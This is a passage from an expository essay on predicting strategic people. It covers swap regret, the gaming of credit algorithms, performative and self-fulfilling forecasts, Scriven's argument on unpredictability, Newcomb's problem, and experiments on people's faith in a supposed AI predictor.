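| **Subject chooses B** | 0, −1 | −2, +1 | +2, 0 |

The subject wants to choose B while the predictor passes. Openly committing to B doesn't work, because a predictor that expects B more than half the time will guess B. The subject's Stackelberg value, the most they can get by committing openly, is therefore 0.

Suppose the predictor always picks the response that would have earned the most so far. Several popular learning algorithms do roughly this, and Deng and colleagues call such methods "mean-based". The subject chooses A for 500 rounds and then B for 500. The table shows what each response would have earned the predictor in total.

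| After round | Always guess A | Always guess B | Always pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | +50 | −500 | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 |

The predictor guesses A until about round 550. From then until the end, passing has the best record, because guessing B has not made up its losses from the first half. The subject earns 2 in each of these last 450 rounds, for a total of 900, or an average of 0.9 per round over all 1,000 rounds.

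The predictor ends with a total of 0, and no fixed response would have done better, so it has no regret. Its mistake is visible only in the rounds where it passed, when guessing B would have earned 450. *Swap regret* measures this kind of mistake by comparing, for each response, what the predictor earned when it used that response with what it would have earned by using a different one every time instead. Deng and colleagues prove that, in every game, a subject facing a predictor with low swap regret can earn no more than the Stackelberg value.

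These proofs show what a subject could do with full knowledge of the learning rule. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments described earlier, most people managed to exploit only the simplest bots.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest defence is to keep the rule secret. This mostly worked in Kenya, where the standard rule had an error of $3.78 when kept secret, only slightly higher than the $3.66 measured when people had nothing to gain. But the participants had little time to experiment, and a determined subject can learn a secret rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to work out how a lender's algorithm approved loans, then took $30,000 in a day.

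A predictor can also use only features that are hard to fake, but this wastes information because some of the most informative features are easy to change, such as the phone's average battery level in the Kenyan data. The robust rule can keep such features and give them less weight, but it requires measuring how hard each feature is to change. The researchers tried asking 171 people to estimate this difficulty as an alternative to running an experiment. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, rules based on these estimates predicted income clearly better than the standard rule did, and intelligence about equally well.

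Low weights can also be hard to maintain. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* recommends "flattening" a rule, which means committing to put less weight on the data than will seem best once the data arrive. People then manipulate less, so the data become more informative, and the designer is tempted to raise the weight again. A search engine or a government may be able to resist, but lenders in a competitive market may not, because a rival that puts more weight on the data will make better decisions in the short run.

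Randomising protects a predictor in matching pennies, but it can lower accuracy when the subject wants one particular output. Suppose the lender in the earlier example keeps its threshold at 5 weeks but decides half of all applications by coin toss. Reaching the threshold is now worth only £5, so applicants add at most one week. The rule is right for 90% of the applications it decides, up from 80%, but the coin is right for only half of the others, so overall accuracy falls to 70%.

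Keeping people uncertain about the weights may not help either. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, people respond to the average weight they expect, so uncertainty discourages only those who dislike risk from misleading the predictor. The 2020 version of the study adds that a random rule defeats a main purpose of transparency, which is to let people know how they are being judged.

Many companies retrain the predictor after people have adapted. If the lender does this after using a threshold of 5, it will find that 6 fits the new data better. Once applicants adapt to 6, the lender sees 30 people with exactly six weeks, of whom 20 repay. Raising the threshold to 7 seems to lose 20 good borrowers to avoid 10 bad ones, so the lender stays at 6 with 90% accuracy. It would discover that 7 gives 100% only if it worked out how applicants would respond to that threshold.

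Retraining may never produce a stable rule. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show this danger, a model retrained on the latest data kept switching between two bad rules. Each rule fitted the data it was trained on but failed as soon as people responded to it. In a similar simulation in the 2020 version, retraining on all past data approached a good rule, but only after more than 1,000 rounds. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was slight for income, but for intelligence it left the retrained rule less accurate than the original.

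## When the prediction itself changes the choice

A shopper who browses budget brands to get a lower price changes the evidence behind a prediction. People can also react to the prediction itself, because someone may tell them what they are expected to do, or because a prediction they never see may determine what they will get. A prediction is *self-defeating* if people's reactions to it make it false, and *self-fulfilling* if they make it true.

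### The contrary subject

Suppose a predictor must tell a subject whether they will turn their head left or right, and the subject has decided to do the opposite. If the predictor says "left", the subject turns right, and vice versa. Either prediction will be false, so more data or computing power can't help.

A prediction can still be right if it is hidden from the subject, for example in a sealed envelope, because the subject then has nothing to contradict and will choose for some other reason. *Self-Prediction*, an encyclopedia entry, suggests making the prediction in a dungeon or on a distant planet so that it can't reach the subject in time. The entry also points out that a simple machine could be just as unpredictable as a person when it is told the prediction. Nobody would credit a lamp with free will, but one wired to switch on whenever someone types "off", and off whenever someone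 types "on", would falsify every prediction announced to it.

A predictor can reveal its prediction by acting on it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, an insurer turns down a driver with a bad record. The driver can infer that the insurer expects another accident, and so may drive more carefully.

### Scriven's argument

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) argues that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps its guess secret. He considers a "contrapredictive" person, who values surprising the predictor more than getting the better option. In the earlier example, where A is worth 3, B is worth 2 and a correct prediction reduces the person's total by L, this is true whenever L is more than 1, which is also when flipping a coin becomes worthwhile.

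A coin surprises the predictor only half the time when there are two options. The subject does better by working out the predictor's guess and choosing the other option. Scriven's argument runs as follows:

1. The predictor infers the choice from some body of information.
2. The subject knows what that information is and can work out everything it implies before having to choose.
3. Suppose the information implies that the subject will choose A.
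4. The subject works this out and chooses B.
5. The information therefore implied something false, so correct information can't imply any particular choice.

If the subject wants to contradict the prediction, the predictor can't rely on reversing its guess, because the subject can work out the reversal too and contradict the final guess. A third person watching both of them might foresee the outcome, but only if the subject doesn't know what this observer knows or doesn't mind the observer predicting their choice.

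Scriven accepts that the choice has causes and that someone could explain it afterwards. He concludes that a choice can be fully determined and still be impossible to predict. He also advises a predictor with secret information about a subject to save it for an occasion when a lot is at stake, because using the information tends to reveal it, and the subject will then allow for it.

### The missing premise

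In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson reply that the argument needs both the predictor and the subject to finish their calculations, even though each has to work out what the other will calculate. If the predictor can't finish, its failure shows only that it wasn't powerful enough. If the subject can't finish, they don't learn the prediction and can't contradict it.

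Suppose, for illustration, that each side needs more steps of calculation than the other side uses.

| Steps available to predictor | Steps available to subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 500 | Only the predictor finishes, and its prediction can be right |
| 500 | 1,000 | Only the subject finishes, and the predictor has to guess |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | Neither finishes |

Scriven's argument needs a case in which both the predictor and the subject finish their calculations, and there isn't one here. Lewis and Richardson call his unstated assumption that both can finish the "Compatibility Premise" and see no reason to accept it. Without it, every predictor has some possible subject that it can't predict, but any subject can still be predicted by some possible predictor. This falls short of what Scriven wanted to show, which was that there could be a subject whom no predictor could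 predict.

If Scriven instead supposed that the subject could calculate without limit, the predictor could be unlimited too, and neither would ever stop calculating unless the Compatibility Premise is true. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply seems right, and it means the limit depends on whether the predictor or the person can calculate more, rather than applying to all prediction. A modern predictor can usually calculate more than a person, but it loses that advantage when its prediction is announced, because the person then learns the result without having to calculate it.

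### Forecasts that come true after publication

A forecaster who can announce a probability has more room than one who must answer yes or no. Suppose an app tells a user each morning how likely they are to go for a run. Without a forecast they would go on 80% of days. A high forecast makes them complacent, so that if the app announces a probability q, they actually go with probability

R(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q

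If the app announces 80%, the user runs on only 50% of days. But if it announces 60%, the user runs on 60% of days (0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6), so the forecast is correct. A forecast q that equals the resulting probability, so that R(q) = q, is called a *fixed point*.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that under general conditions a public forecast can be correct even after people react to it. Herbert Simon published a similar result about elections in the same year. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the idea with a square that has the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. If people's reaction has no jumps, the line showing the outcome for each forecast is unbroken, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere between the left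 and right sides of the square. The forecast at that point is correct.

The yes-or-no case has no such forecast because no announcement lies between yes and no. Scriven points out in reply to Simon that forecasts of probabilities and percentages can have the same problem if people's reaction changes abruptly at some forecast value. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but supporters making up 5% of all voters will switch sides if a poll shows the candidate winning. A forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 47%, and any other forecast produces 52%, so no forecast is right. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues explain in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that voters who turn towards the trailing side like this produce an *underdog effect*, and those who turn towards the leader produce a *bandwagon effect*.

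If the same voters switch gradually as the forecast rises from 49% to 51%, a forecast of about 49.9% comes true. But a pollster wouldn't find it by publishing each result as the next forecast. Starting from a forecast of 50%, the results would be 49.5%, 50.75% and 47.6%, and would then alternate between 52% and 47% indefinitely. The same method works for the running app, where the figures go from 80% to 50%, 65%, 57.5% and 61.25% and settle at 60%. It works there because the runner's reaction is smaller than the change in the forecast, whereas the voters' reaction is two and a half times that change.

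To calculate the right forecast directly, a forecaster must know how people will react to it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must even know how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, shows that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in a well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

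A forecast can also be correct but of little use. The app's 60% is correct, but someone betting each morning on what the runner will do would be right on only 60% of days, compared with 80% if the app had given no forecast. Scriven claims that a contrary subject can falsify statistical forecasts too, by doing something (100 − r)% of the time when the forecast is r%. The only correct forecast for that subject is 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

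In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster describe a learning process in which all the players use a public forecast to choose their moves. The forecasts are frequently close to a Nash equilibrium, which in matching pennies means 50% for heads and 50% for tails.

When people follow a forecast instead of opposing it, more than one forecast may be correct. Suppose another runner is easily discouraged, and runs on 10% of days if the forecast is below 50% and on 90% of days otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are then both correct and equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, though the runner might care a great deal which one the app announces.

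### Gaining accuracy by changing people

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the predicted outcome. In their example, a bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their framework includes, as a special case, people who change their data to get a better output, but it doesn't model what those people want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the framework assumes only that people's data change smoothly when the model changes.

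Perdomo and colleagues separate two goals. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data people produce in response to it. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error once people have reacted to it. The lender described earlier stayed at a threshold of six weeks of saving although seven would have been more accurate, so that rule was stable but not optimal.

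They illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A similar example with numbers is a website that predicts whether people will watch a thriller and displays the film more prominently to those it expects to watch. The audience has equal numbers of thriller fans and people who dislike thrillers. If the website forecasts a 50% chance of watching for everyone, 70% of fans watch, and each ten points added to the forecast for fans raises that share by two points. In the other group, 30% watch at a 50% forecast, and each ten points subtracted from the forecast lowers that share by two points. The errors for the two groups are therefore the same size when their forecasts are equally far from 50% in opposite directions.

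| Website's approach | Forecast for fans | Fans who watch | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable forecast | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Lowest error | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The last forecast is more than six points too high, but it has the lowest error because it makes fans easier to predict. Squared error and log loss are guaranteed to reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A website judged by plain accuracy would forecast 100%, since 80% of fans would then watch.

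A predictor can reduce its error by learning what people are like or by pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these *learning* and *steering*. Steering can happen without anyone planning it, because a designer who tries several models and keeps the one with the lowest error after release will tend to favour models that steer.

Simple retraining wouldn't lead the website there. Starting from 70%, it would move to 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at the stable 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function meets certain conditions and people's reactions are weak enough. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close, so there isn't much to gain from steering.

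### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the prediction determines how much money is on offer, but the subject doesn't learn the prediction before choosing. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

A predictor with an excellent record has already prepared two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the predictor expected the subject to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the subject to take both.

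| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Subject takes only the second box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Subject takes both** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In 1974, Martin Gardner gave over his *Scientific American* column to Nozick's reply to readers' letters. Gardner, in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, prints both of the main arguments. The argument for taking one box is:

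1. If I take only the second box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, so the million is there.
2. If I take both, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen that, so the second box is empty.
3. I should choose the option with the higher average payoff, using the probability of each outcome given that I choose that option.

The argument for taking both is:

1. The million is already in the second box or it isn't, and nothing I do now can change that.
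2. If it is there, taking both boxes gets me $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000.
3. If it isn't, taking both gets me $1,000 instead of nothing.
4. If one option is better in every possible state of the world, and my choice doesn't affect which state is real, I should take that option.

Both sides can accept the facts in the earlier steps of each argument, but they disagree about the last step. *Evidential* decision theory holds that a choice matters partly as evidence about the past, while *causal* decision theory holds that only its effects matter.

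Nozick defends taking both boxes with another example. A person's father is one of two men, one of whom carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines people towards scholarship. The person prefers an academic career but considers playing baseball instead, because choosing the academic life would be evidence of having the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since a career can't change who someone's father is. He admits that Newcomb's problem is less clear, and that anyone using the comparison must explain why it is less clear.

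The usual objection to taking both boxes is that people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one leave with a million. Nozick and others who favor taking both accept this, but still think it is the right choice once the contents are fixed. Of the first 148 readers who wrote in with a solution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* cites a later survey of philosophers in which about 31% favored one box and 40% favored both.

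### How accurate the predictor has to be

The first argument doesn't need a nearly perfect predictor. If the predictor is right with probability a whichever choice the subject makes, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One box is better if

a > 0.5005

In Newcomb's problem, if the first box holds a sure amount S and the second may hold a prize L, taking only the second box has the higher expected value when the predictor's accuracy is above (L + S)/(2L). SEER, the 1950s coin-matching machine, was right 53.3% of the time. At that accuracy, with S = $1,000 and L = $1,000,000, taking only the second box would be worth $533,000 on average, and taking both would be worth $468,000.

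The condition that accuracy is the same for both choices matters. Suppose 90% of people take one box and the predictor expects everyone to. It is right 90% of the time, but the million is always there, so a person's choice is no evidence of what the box contains. The evidential argument depends on how much more likely the million is for people who take one box than for people who take both. With the usual sums, the difference has to exceed a tenth of a percentage point.

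Some of Gardner's readers wanted to mislead the predictor. If it made its prediction after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try to decide on one box, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. Nozick remarks that they "gave the predictor too little credit", since a good enough predictor would also foresee the change of mind.

### Coin flips and undecided people

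A subject could also flip a coin, which guarantees a break-even result in matching pennies. Nozick rules this out as a way of winning by having the predictor leave the second box empty if it expects the subject to base the choice on a random event. Flipping a coin then brings either nothing or $1,000, for an average of $500, which is worse than taking both boxes. Coin flips remain unpredictable, but the rule gives people a reason not to use them, so the predictor doesn't have to forecast them.

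But people can be unpredictable without flipping a coin, for example if they find the two arguments equally convincing. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* describes a hypothetical predictor that has been right in all 67 previous cases, and argues that this is realistic because people often have strong opinions about the problem. That may be true of those people, but it doesn't help predict someone without a strong opinion.

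Suppose 80 of every 100 people have firm views, which a predictor reads correctly 99% of the time, and the other 20 are undecided, so it predicts their choices correctly only half the time. Its overall accuracy is about 89%. An undecided person would be wrong to apply that figure to their own case, because the million is no more likely to be there if they take one box than if they take both. The predictor would get 67 predictions in a row right in this population only about once in 2,000 attempts, so such a record would suggest that very few of the people tested were undecided.

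An indifferent person can still be predictable. A small habit or a passing thought may decide the choice, and the right input may reveal it, as brain signals did for the epilepsy patients playing matching pennies. A predictor in Newcomb's problem has a harder task because it must fill the boxes before the subject has finished thinking. It could predict undecided people accurately only if something it can already measure will later decide their choice.

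### Early experiments

In early experiments, most participants took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* lists 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 study by MacCrimmon and Larson, and 65% of 40 participants in a 1992 study by Shafir and Tversky. Some participants may have thought their choice could affect the earlier prediction. Shafir and Tversky tried to prevent this by making the predictor a computer program that used a database of earlier choices. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* also reports two new studies. A majority again took one box in the first, but a majority took both in the second, which did more to rule out any influence on the past.

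The proportion of people who take one box may therefore partly reflect how well they understand the rules. Both sides of the philosophical debate would agree that someone who believes their choice can still change the contents has a good reason to take one box.

### An AI predictor that made no predictions

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments, four studies with 1,305 people in total. Participants could take both of two boxes or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. Box B contained $3 if an "AI system" had supposedly predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. Participants knew that their choice could not change the contents, and they were not told how accurate the system was.

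None of the studies used a real prediction. In the first, the "AI" was an animated robot whose eyes followed the cursor, and the program always filled Box B. In one version of the second, participants exchanged eight messages with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to make them feel understood and to end by claiming to know what they would do, without stating a prediction. The studies therefore measured how people react to the idea of an AI predictor, not whether AI can predict them.

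In the control conditions, a random device set the contents. The third study used imaginary situations instead of money. In one, a company offers jobs only to candidates it expects not to interview elsewhere, and a candidate waiting for its decision must choose whether to attend another interview.

| Study | One box, AI predictor | One box, control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, 200 people | 41.0% | 26.0% |
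| Second, no interaction beforehand | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Second, after a chat or practice draws | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| Third, imaginary situations | 26.7% | 10.6% |

Across the first two studies, the odds of taking one box were 3.39 times as high with the supposed AI. Chatting with the AI made no detectable difference. In the third study, 36.6% of people gave the one-box answer with a human expert, a somewhat larger effect than with AI, so the reaction isn't specific to machines.

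Naito and Shirado report that taking one box reduced earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%. Both percentages come from the same average loss. Everyone who takes one box gives up $1, and 42.9% of people in the AI conditions took one box, so the average loss was about 43 cents per person. That is 10.7% of the $4 they could have had if Box B was always full, and 42.9% of the $1 they could have had if it was always empty.

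### How fixed predictions became more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people faced the same choice five times and learned the prediction and the result after each round. The "AI" predicted one box for about half of them and both boxes for the rest. Each person's prediction stayed the same in every round, but overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

The starting accuracy follows from the design. If a proportion x of each group takes one box, the predictions are right for x of one group and 1 − x of the other, which averages 50% whatever x is. Accuracy could rise only if the two groups began to behave differently. Among people with the two-box prediction, the share taking one box fell to 30.6%, so the prediction was right for 69.4% of them. Among those with the one-box prediction, it was right for about half throughout.

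Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, which it was in the sense that the prediction left Box B empty, which changed what people did. People didn't need to believe in the AI to change their choices. Those who took only Box B got nothing, and after a few rounds many of them tried the other option. They would probably have done the same if the researchers had left the box empty without mentioning a prediction. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy stayed at about 58% on average, so the experience didn't seem to strengthen their faith in it.

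The predictor had no inputs, and its 8.5-point improvement in accuracy came entirely from changes in the participants. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures might still conclude that the system was learning about its users.

### Whether belief in the predictor explains the choices

With $1 in Box A and up to $3 in Box B, the threshold for the evidential argument is

(3 + 1) / (2 × 3) = 66.7%

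This is far above the 50.05% in the original problem because the sure amount is a third of the prize instead of a thousandth. After choosing, participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would match their choice. Their average estimate was 62.1% without the chat and 62.9% with it, compared with about 50% for the random device. At 62%, taking one box is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, and taking both is worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14, so someone with the average belief should take both boxes on either theory.

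The researchers found no significant difference in estimates between people who took one box and people who took both. If evidential reasoning were the main explanation for taking one box, the estimates of people who did so should have been clearly higher. It could still explain some people's choices, because an average can hide individual estimates above two thirds, and at those estimates evidential reasoning favors taking one box.

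Naito and Shirado propose that people also differ in *internal coherence*, or how strongly they expect their final choice to match the one they had anticipated. Coherence can't solve the problem for someone with the average belief, because the two-thirds threshold already assumes perfect coherence. In their statistical model, coherence was higher with the AI than with the random device, but the probability that the difference was real was only 83%.

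The explanations of a few participants who took one box suggest a different motive. They wrote that they expected the AI to predict the safe choice, so they did the opposite. They behaved like Scriven's contrary subject, but in this game they get nothing if they are right about the prediction, because Box B is empty when the AI has predicted that they will take both boxes. Naito and Shirado write that over 40% of participants treated AI as a predictive authority. That figure is probably too high, because some of those people were trying to defy the AI, and between 15% and 26% of participants took one box even when a random device determined whether Box B was filled.

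An experiment with a real predictor would be a better test of the original problem. Tabatabaeian, Pilkington and Dale (2015), in *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques*, report that mouse movements helped them predict people's choices in advance with 73% accuracy. That would exceed the two-thirds threshold for Naito and Shirado's payoffs if the accuracy were the same for both choices. But the abstract doesn't include how many people chose each option, and if 73% took one box, a predictor that always guessed "one box" would have been just as accurate.
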